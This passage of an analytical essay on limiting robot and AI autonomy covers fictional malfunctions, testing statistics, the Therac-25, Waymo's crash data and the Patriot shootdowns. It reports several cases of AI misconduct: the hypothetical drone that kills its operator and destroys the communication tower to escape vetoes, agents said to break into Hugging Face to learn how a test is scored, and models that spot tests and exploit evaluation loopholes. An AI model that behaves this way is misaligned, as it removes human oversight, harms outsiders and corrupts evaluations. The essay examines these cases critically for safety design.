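The 1987 film *RoboCop* contains probably the best-known malfunction of an armed robot in fiction. An executive at Omni Consumer Products demonstrates ED-209, a heavy two-legged police robot, to the board and asks a junior colleague, Kinney, to point a pistol at it. The robot orders Kinney to drop the weapon and gives him 20 seconds to comply. He drops it at once, but the robot goes on counting as if he were still armed. Technicians try to shut it down and fail, and it shoots him dead in what the executive calls a glitch.

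Many people would accept ED-209's rule of using force only against someone who ignores a warning. The robot fails because it does not register that the gun is on the floor. Its perception therefore limits how well any rule about when to use force can work.

The scene supports the first premise. It also shows that humans can be out of the loop in practice even when some of them are at the controls. The technicians had about as much time as the warning gave Kinney, and they had no way to stop the robot within those 20 seconds. The scene is satire, so its details are poor evidence about how engineers behave, but it does show that nobody had taken the precaution of unloading the robot's guns for an indoor demonstration.

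### Murphy and Woods's laws for people

Robin Murphy, an expert on rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, argued in 2009 that Asimov's laws wrongly assign all the duties to the robot. Robots of that time could not reliably recognise people, let alone foresee harm to them, and legal responsibility for an accident falls on whoever built, deployed or failed to supervise the machine. Murphy and Woods therefore proposed three different laws, which Hsu describes in *Science Fiction’s Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*.

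1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and does not conflict with the first two laws.

The first of these would have stopped Silicon Techtronics from selling a robot whose tests were faked. The second addresses the case of the prankster in the park, because a care robot does not need to obey passers-by.

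The third law contains the idea that matters most for limited autonomy, transfer of control, which is when a person takes over from the machine or hands control back. It goes smoothly when the person knows what the machine is doing and has working controls and enough time to use them. Matthews had none of these. The robot's console displayed an instruction to enter an abort command "promptly", which left him responsible for the problem without the means to solve it. Murphy told Hsu that the same trouble comes up "over and over again" with real robots, including at a training site for rescuers where she watched operators struggle to manoeuvre robots and drones.

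Woods's model of good practice is NASA, which gives a spacecraft or rover more freedom when the risk is low and less when something unusual happens. This approach requires somebody to notice in time that the situation has become unusual.

The third law requires some autonomy as well as human control. A Mars rover should keep away from a cliff edge without being told, unless its operators specifically order it over. Murphy and Woods compared a bomb-disposal robot that depends on its operator for everything to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. They also accepted that an aircraft may sometimes have to refuse a pilot's command when there is too little time for a person to react. Their laws are a proposal, drawn from experience with robots and automation, and "the highest standards" leaves a good deal undefined. But they support a more careful version of the third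 premise, that a person speeds up correction if designers have prepared the handover.

### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a rogue drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes his account, which began "We were training it in simulation". In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. The human operator sometimes told it not to attack a site it had found, which cost it points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

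The Society's published summary called this a "simulated test", in a passage Willison (2023) quoted on his blog on 1 June. News sites spread the story, some with headlines such as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. On 2 June the Society added a correction, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said he had misspoken, and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force Times reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

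The correction changed what the story was evidence for. A real simulation would have shown that a training process had produced the drone's behaviour at least once. The thought experiment shows only that a particular way of awarding points would reward it. Hamilton said the Air Force would not "need to" run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was right that nobody has to run a simulation to find a bad incentive, but only experiments could settle how likely a drone would be to discover the incentive and act on it.

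Suppose the drone finds $n$ missile sites worth $v$ points each, and the operator forbids attacks on a fraction $q$ of them. An obedient drone scores $(1-q)nv$ and a drone with no operator scores $nv$, so removing the operator gains it $qnv$. A penalty larger than $qnv$ for killing the operator would remove that incentive, but the drone could still score the full $nv$ by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. The thought experiment is therefore a sound counterexample to the idea that trainers can make a machine safe by penalising each bad action as they think of it.

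The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless the operator objects. If it needed a fresh "yes" for each strike, killing the operator or cutting the link would earn it nothing. The Society's summary said that the human gave the final "go/no go", which sounds like a human in the loop, but the plot requires that the operator can only veto strikes. The story therefore supports requiring approval rather than relying on a veto, provided that the drone cannot tamper with the approval mechanism.

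Experts whom DefenseScoop interviewed disagreed about how seriously to take Hamilton's drone story. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, was sceptical too. He said that programs trained by rewards often do surprising things, but usually by taking their instructions literally, like one that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost. He still called the drone story a good thought experiment, because he wants people in the military to anticipate such surprises.

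Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for that policy, said the episode should increase confidence in the department. This seems too generous, because thinking about a failure is a reason to expect better designs only if somebody then changes the design.

Part of the story has since become less hypothetical. In 2026, OpenAI agents harmed outsiders by breaking into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored, although they did not attack their supervisors. Hamilton's drone supports the first premise in much the same way as these agents do. It also adds a difficulty for the third premise, since a machine with the wrong incentives may gain by removing the person who could correct it.

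### Vivid stories and missing frequencies

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the main objection to all of this evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that people respond to arguments about advanced AI by asking whether it will be like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the films as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet much like Earth, even though they don't believe the films are true.

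He gives several reasons why this goes wrong. Writers choose events that make a good story. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom to point out that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, which may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors but would be dull to watch. A writer also has to commit to one version of events, down to the colour of a character's earrings, while an honest forecaster would spread probability over many versions or admit to not knowing. A film that comes readily to mind also narrows the discussion, because people ask whether its scenario will come true before they have any reason to single it out.

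The green message, the Num Lock light and the cornered operator in Epstein's case make the accident easier to picture, but each detail also makes that exact accident less likely. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being present when such a robot malfunctioned, and the three were independent, all of them would be present in one malfunction out of a thousand. A reader who finds the story convincing because of its details is therefore making a mistake about probability. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the danger because this exact sequence is unlikely, since a runaway arm could kill an operator in many other ways.

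A story can suggest how much harm a malfunction might do and how long a correction might take, but it cannot supply $p$, the probability of a malfunction. The objection therefore defeats any attempt to support the fourth premise with Robbie, Speedy or ED-209 alone. It is much weaker against the other uses of these stories. A counterexample to "always obey" only needs to be possible, and the drone's incentive to destroy the tower follows from how it earns points. Yudkowsky asks for the issue to "be argued in its own right", and neither of these arguments depends on the characters.

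Designers can also reply that they have to consider failures that have not happened yet, because a new kind of machine has no accident record when it first goes to work. If they wait for one, people will be hurt first, and there may be many of them if thousands of machines share a fault. Makers of medical devices already list the ways a product could fail and trace the consequences of each before they sell it. Murphy and Woods make a similar point about robots, that nobody can predict a particular disturbance in detail but disturbances are virtually certain to occur.

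This reply justifies imagining failures, but not paying to prevent every imaginable failure, since there are endlessly many. Designers need at least a rough estimate of $p$, from tests or from similar machines, before adopting an expensive precaution such as a full-time supervisor for every robot. When a precaution costs almost nothing, they can act on the possibility alone. For example, Omni Consumer Products could have taken the bullets out of ED-209 before the board meeting without any accident statistics.

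## Why testing cannot rule out a software malfunction

Tests can show that a machine's failure rate is below some limit, but that limit depends on how many tests the machine has passed. A few thousand clean runs might justify letting a robot vacuum cleaner run unsupervised, but not trusting the flight controls of an airliner. This matters because the first premise of the argument for limiting autonomy is that nobody can rule out a malfunction. A designer who could rule one out would have little reason to add a supervisor.

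### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a machine completes $n$ test tasks without failing. Each task has the same unknown probability $p$ of failure, whatever happened in the others, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

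After $n$ trials without failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the warehouse robot crosses a busy aisle 300 times without incident, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one crossing in 100. But if the robot makes 300 crossings a day, it could still fail up to three times a day on average.

The same formula works for hours of operation. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or almost 700 years for all 500 warehouse robots.

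Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

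The $3/n$ figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate. A robot that completes 300 crossings without failing might fail only once in a billion, but 300 crossings can't distinguish it from a robot that fails once in 200. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the software stays the same and that someone would notice a failure. If any of these assumptions is false, the true failure rate can be higher than $3/n$.

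### Attempts to get by with fewer tests

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered how much a clean record reveals about the future in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer starts with no information about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for $T$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

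$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

When $t = T$ this probability is one half, so the observer should give only even odds that the system will last as long again. Designers usually have other evidence, such as their record with similar products or the care they took in development. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence could strengthen the case modestly, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to reach one failure in a billion hours.

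Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Edward Adams of IBM found in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) that about a third of the faults in the large programs he studied would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Removing one of these faults barely changes the failure rate, and a large program may contain many of them.

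Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately, then take a vote among the programs' outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in a billion. About 3,000 tests of each program without a failure would then support that one-in-a-billion rate, which would otherwise take three billion tests.

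In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Joint failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently, because programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

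The experiment shows that engineers can't assume programs fail independently and multiply their probabilities of failure. It doesn't show how often professional teams make matching mistakes, because the programmers were students all working on one problem. Voting can still help, because a majority of several programs can be right more often than one program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no statistical method could establish, before use, the reliability that life-critical software needs. Engineers had hoped to reduce testing by using separate versions of a program, but showing that the versions fail together rarely enough would take about as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli did not claim that life-critical software is unreliable, and some of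 it may well meet the standard even if no one can prove it.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not there. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to do the same checks.

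On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected it within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software kept the old setting. The patient should have received about 180 rads and probably received more than 16,000. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain.

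AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. After a second overdose three weeks later, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that the fault depended on how fast the operator typed. She had become quick with practice, and someone testing the machine slowly and carefully would never have triggered it.

The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first accident. By the $3/n$ rule, 500 treatments without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.6 per cent. But AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and it left out programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them. Supporting that figure by testing would take 300 billion trials without a failure.

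The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. When students at the University of Chicago entered data in unusual ways, its fuses blew, but hardware interlocks cut the beam, so nobody received an overdose. Years of safe use had made the code look trustworthy, though much of that safety came from the interlocks.

A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A variable in the program counted up and returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped its check of the turntable's position. An operator who pressed a button at exactly that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL had already corrected the editing fault, but that gave it little evidence about whether other faults remained.

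AECL developed the software poorly even by the standards of the time, with little documentation and little testing of individual parts of the program. Better engineers might have found both faults, so the case is weak evidence about how often carefully made software fails. It is still good evidence against removing a physical safeguard because the software has worked so far.

### Normal accidents

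Each fault in the Therac-25 was in one program, where a thorough review might have found it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have accidents even when every part is of reasonable quality. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it.

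Perrow's main example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells step by step. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

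All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. In the meantime, some of their corrections were wrong, although they acted on the best information they had. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Inspectors could have tested the seal, the valves and the lights separately and still not predicted the accident, because it depended on several of them failing together. Testing every combination is unrealistic, since a system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four.

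Perrow's critics reply that some complex and tightly coupled systems have very good safety records. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, 1991) credits the safety of air traffic control and aircraft carriers to constant training, redundancy and a readiness to let the person closest to the problem decide. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s, and claims only that accidents become inevitable over a long enough time. That is true of anything with a constant chance of failing, however small. Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining why component tests miss some accidents than for predicting how many there will be, so it supports the first premise but gives no value for $p$.

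A warehouse with 500 robots probably has some of both properties. The robots share aisles, chargers and a network, so a robot that stops for a good reason can block others in ways nobody tested. The warehouse is less tightly coupled than a reactor, though, because most robots can safely stand still while someone works out what went wrong.

### What learned models add

Engineers can at least write down what an ordinary program should do and compare its behaviour with that. No one can write a complete specification for a model that recognises people in camera images, because no one can define what every person looks like in pixels. Developers instead test the model on labelled examples, and these tests are informative only if the examples resemble what the machine will encounter.

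A small calculation shows how much depends on this resemblance. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the situations in real use are of kinds that the tests left out. A clean record of $n$ tests limits the failure rate in familiar situations to about $3/n$ but reveals nothing about the others, where the machine might fail every time. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

$$(1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u.$$

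With a million tests without a failure, the first term is about three in a million. If one situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the second term is 1,000 in a million, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

Older automation also has trouble with unfamiliar situations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that systems built from hand-written rules often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in new ones. Neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, have an additional weakness. Someone can alter an input so that the network misidentifies it with high confidence. A test set of ordinary photographs would not reveal this weakness.

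Conditions can also change after testing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that learned to recognise combatants by uniforms that an army later replaces. The weapon's old test score then no longer describes its accuracy, even though the model has not changed. The paper's conclusion that nobody can reliably control such weapons goes further than its evidence, which is largely a set of imagined scenarios. The point about changing conditions does not depend on that conclusion, and it applies equally to a warehouse robot that learned to recognise staff by jackets that are later replaced.

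The most capable AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The $3/n$ rule assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real tasks. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, adding more tests that it can detect won't make the sample fair.

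Software updates also weaken earlier evidence. A fleet that drives five million miles a week would take 55 weeks to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If its owner releases new software every two months, no version will be driven that far. Some of the old evidence still applies after a small change, since most of the system is the same. But retraining a model can change its response to inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so engineers can't always tell which evidence still applies.

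### Small programs and formal proof

Engineers can sometimes avoid the statistics by using formal verification. They write the specification in a mathematical language and prove, with a computer checking each step, that the program satisfies it for every possible input. The proof covers inputs that no tester thought of, including the eight-second correction and the 256th pass.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues describe the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Testing and use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the whole effort took about 20 person-years.

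Independent evidence also suggests that proofs prevent errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Every compiler they tried mistranslated some of the programs. In CompCert, a compiler with a largely verified design, they found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover.

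Verification is therefore a strong reply to the claim that all software must contain bugs, but it is limited by what engineers prove and what they assume. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the code correctly. A program can also satisfy a specification that is wrong, as with the 1984 die-casting robot, whose program did not cover a blocked movement.

Verification is expensive, which limits it to fairly small programs. This is one reason to put the most important checks in a separate safety monitor small enough to verify. Researchers can also prove some narrow properties of learned models. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved such properties for networks of 300 neurons that take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Proving that a much larger network recognises every pedestrian would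 first require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

### Waymo's crash record

The other main reply is that large fleets can collect the data that test programmes could not. The best example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

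The most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers, compared the cars with human-driven vehicles of the same type on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such collisions causing injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent), and those deploying an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98 per cent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

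Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. They read the crash narratives that companies must file with the government. Because companies must report even scrapes that most drivers would ignore, the researchers picked out the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

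IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* bases its result on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. A standard calculation from that count puts Waymo's crash rate roughly 60 to 76 per cent below that of human drivers. This range does not allow for errors of judgement in reading the crash narratives. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

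Empty cars may explain part of the difference in injuries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Driverless crashes are less likely than human ones to injure anyone, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that gap to the empty cars. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. In its data to June 2026, airbag crashes and injury crashes were both about 82 per cent less frequent than with human drivers. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, although they may still make the injury reduction look somewhat larger than it is.

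Waymo's fleet has therefore driven enough miles to overcome the statistical objection for ordinary crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so by the $3/n$ rule, only about 800,000 miles without such a crash would be needed to show that the fleet does no worse. Serious injuries are rarer, but the evidence is still strong. Waymo's figures imply about three serious or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and even with so few events the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

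Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports for 2021 to 2024, but the absence of deaths in 50 million miles shows only that the death rate is below about six per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the national average for human drivers. At the average rate, we would expect only about three deaths even in 271.3 million miles. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and does not report them separately.

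The 271.3 million miles also combine many software and hardware versions, so they don't establish the failure rate of the version now on the road. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities where Waymo now operates get little snow. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. The cars can also request information from a remote human agent in difficult situations, so their record is poor evidence about machines that work without human help.

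Other companies cannot rely on that result either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system had six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. Testing was worthwhile here because it exposed a bad system before it reached the public.

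Butler and Finelli's point that testing cannot provide enough evidence before use still holds, because a fleet gathers most of its evidence on public roads, where other people share the risk. Crash rates are also least informative about faults that every car shares. If an update made every car misread a new kind of roadworks sign, many crashes could happen within hours. Millions of safe miles on earlier versions would be weak evidence that this was unlikely.

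## Why harm grows when nobody can intervene

A failing machine can go on doing harm until something stops it, so the second premise of the argument for limits links the amount of harm to how long the failure lasts. The most detailed defence of this premise is in Scharre's 2016 report on autonomous weapons. He accepts that a weapon working alone may fail less often than one that waits for approval, but worries that each failure could do far more damage.

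### Hazard, time to correction and damage potential

Scharre's "inherent hazard" is the harm that could follow if a machine does its task wrongly. It depends on the task and the surroundings, so a driverless car has a lower hazard on a closed track than on a crowded street. Damage potential, the harm a failing machine can do before someone corrects it, depends on this hazard and on how long the correction takes. A weapon's damage potential also depends on how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

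How quickly a malfunction is corrected depends on the kind of human control. With a human in the loop, the person may still approve a wrong action, but can see the result and refuse the next one. With a human on the loop, harm continues while the person notices the failure, works out what is wrong and acts, which can take even experts a long time. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings, even though the crew had heard a bang. With the human out of the loop, the failure lasts until the task ends or someone discovers the result. For example, a faulty thermostat can overheat an empty house until the owner comes home.

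Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. He supposes that all four use the same targeting software and that it begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Which radar to attack | About 4.5 minutes | One |
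| Harpy, a munition that circles in search of radars | Which area to search | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Whether to attack each target | Many hours | Usually one before the operator refuses further attacks |
| Drone that attacks by itself (hypothetical) | Which area to patrol | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

Scharre gives the Harpy a higher damage potential than the HARM because it searches longer and over a wider area. But each can destroy only one target, so the longer search mainly makes a mistake more likely, and it increases the damage only when an operator launches several. Suppose an operator launches one every ten minutes and learns of the fault only when the first one hits something. The first HARM would hit before the operator launched another, but as many as 15 Harpies could be in the air before the first one hit,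 and the operator might be unable to recall them.

### The runaway gun

A runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Scharre uses it as a metaphor for a failing autonomous weapon, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) explains. The crew of a runaway gun can break the ammunition link or point the barrel somewhere safe. Autonomous weapons lack this safeguard only if the human is out of the loop, although the article claims that they lack it "by definition". A weapon with a human on the loop may have a crew who can do something similar.

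The metaphor also shows that harm does not grow for ever. If a gun fires $r$ rounds a second and has $N$ rounds, the number it has fired after $t$ seconds is

$$\min(rt,\,N).$$

A gun firing ten rounds a second empties a 200-round belt in 20 seconds. A crew that breaks the belt after five seconds prevents 150 shots, but one that takes 25 seconds prevents none. The second premise therefore holds only until the machine runs out of ammunition, power or things to damage. Designers can also reduce damage potential without making anyone react faster, for example by using a 50-round belt so that the gun can fire at most 50 rounds.

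### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. The Patriot also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which sends coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

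The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing failures. The Patriot's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

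The Patriot needed the soldiers' approval to fire, and they gave it. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The Ministry also says that if the soldiers had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. The approval requirement therefore gave them a chance to prevent the mistake, but they had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

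After this, crews kept the Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic firing mode, and it fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Its onboard radar may have locked onto the plane because the plane happened to be nearby, but Army investigators could not establish the reason. By Scharre's account, the operator did not realize that the switch would let the Patriot fire, so nobody had approved the shot in any useful sense. This doesn't fit his statement that humans were in the loop for both shootdowns.

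US commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The order was easier to enforce because the crews were beside their weapons. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that they could have physically disabled a Patriot to prevent more shootdowns. A remote "kill switch" works only if the communications link is intact and the software still responds to commands. A fault or a hacker that makes a weapon fire at friendly aircraft might also keep it from responding to the command to stop. Scharre adds that designers must decide whether a supervised weapon that loses contact stops attacking, which he calls "fail-safe", or continues alone, which he calls "fail-deadly".

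Scharre argues that a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. Some evidence supports this, because the mistake that destroyed the Tornado could probably have happened again. CBS News reported that Patriots had kept targeting friendly planes on the test range in the 1990s. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked onto his plane. But Scharre doesn't say how many times crews declined to fire at wrongly classified aircraft, so we can't tell how many shootdowns they prevented. Human intervention was also slow and incomplete, since the standby order did not save the F/A-18 ten days after the Tornado was lost.

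### One fault in many machines

The criteria that matched the Tornado were part of the Patriot's software, so other batteries with the same settings could have made the same mistake. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type in use at once could cause. By contrast, he argues, one soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

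Differences between people give less protection when they share the same training. Hawley quotes a description of the Patriot crews' culture as emphasising "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," so someone in another battery might well have approved the same shot. Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can remove a fault from every machine, whereas commanders have to retrain each crew.

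A shared fault changes the pattern of harm. Suppose each of the warehouse's 500 robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If they fail independently, one fails about every two hours, and five or more fail in the same hour only about once in 6,000 hours. If every failure comes from a shared fault, the warehouse runs normally for 1,000 hours on average and then all 500 robots fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but a supervisor who could handle one robot every two hours could not handle 500 at once.

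A blinded robot travels 3 m before a supervisor who needs two seconds can react, but only 0.75 m before a device that needs half a second does. Braking adds the same distance in both cases. Across all 500 robots, the distance driven blind before braking totals 1,500 m with the supervisor and 375 m with the devices.

The figure for the supervisor assumes a single control that stops every robot. If the supervisor has to stop them one at a time, at two seconds each, the last robot drives for 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The total blind driving is then

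$$3 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 500) \approx 376{,}000 \text{ m},$$

or 376 km, although walls, shelves and possibly people would stop many of the robots sooner. This total grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size. With a stopping device on each robot, it grows only in proportion to the number of robots, because the devices all act at the same time. They must not share the fault, though. A device that relies on the same blinded camera as the steering would not react at all.

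### If the autonomous machine fails less often

An autonomous machine could do more damage when it fails, but it may also fail less often. Hall (2017), a retired Air Force colonel working for the US Joint Staff, lists safety, reliability and faster reactions among the possible advantages of autonomy in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*. If a machine never gets tired or panics, adding a person could cause more failures than it prevents.

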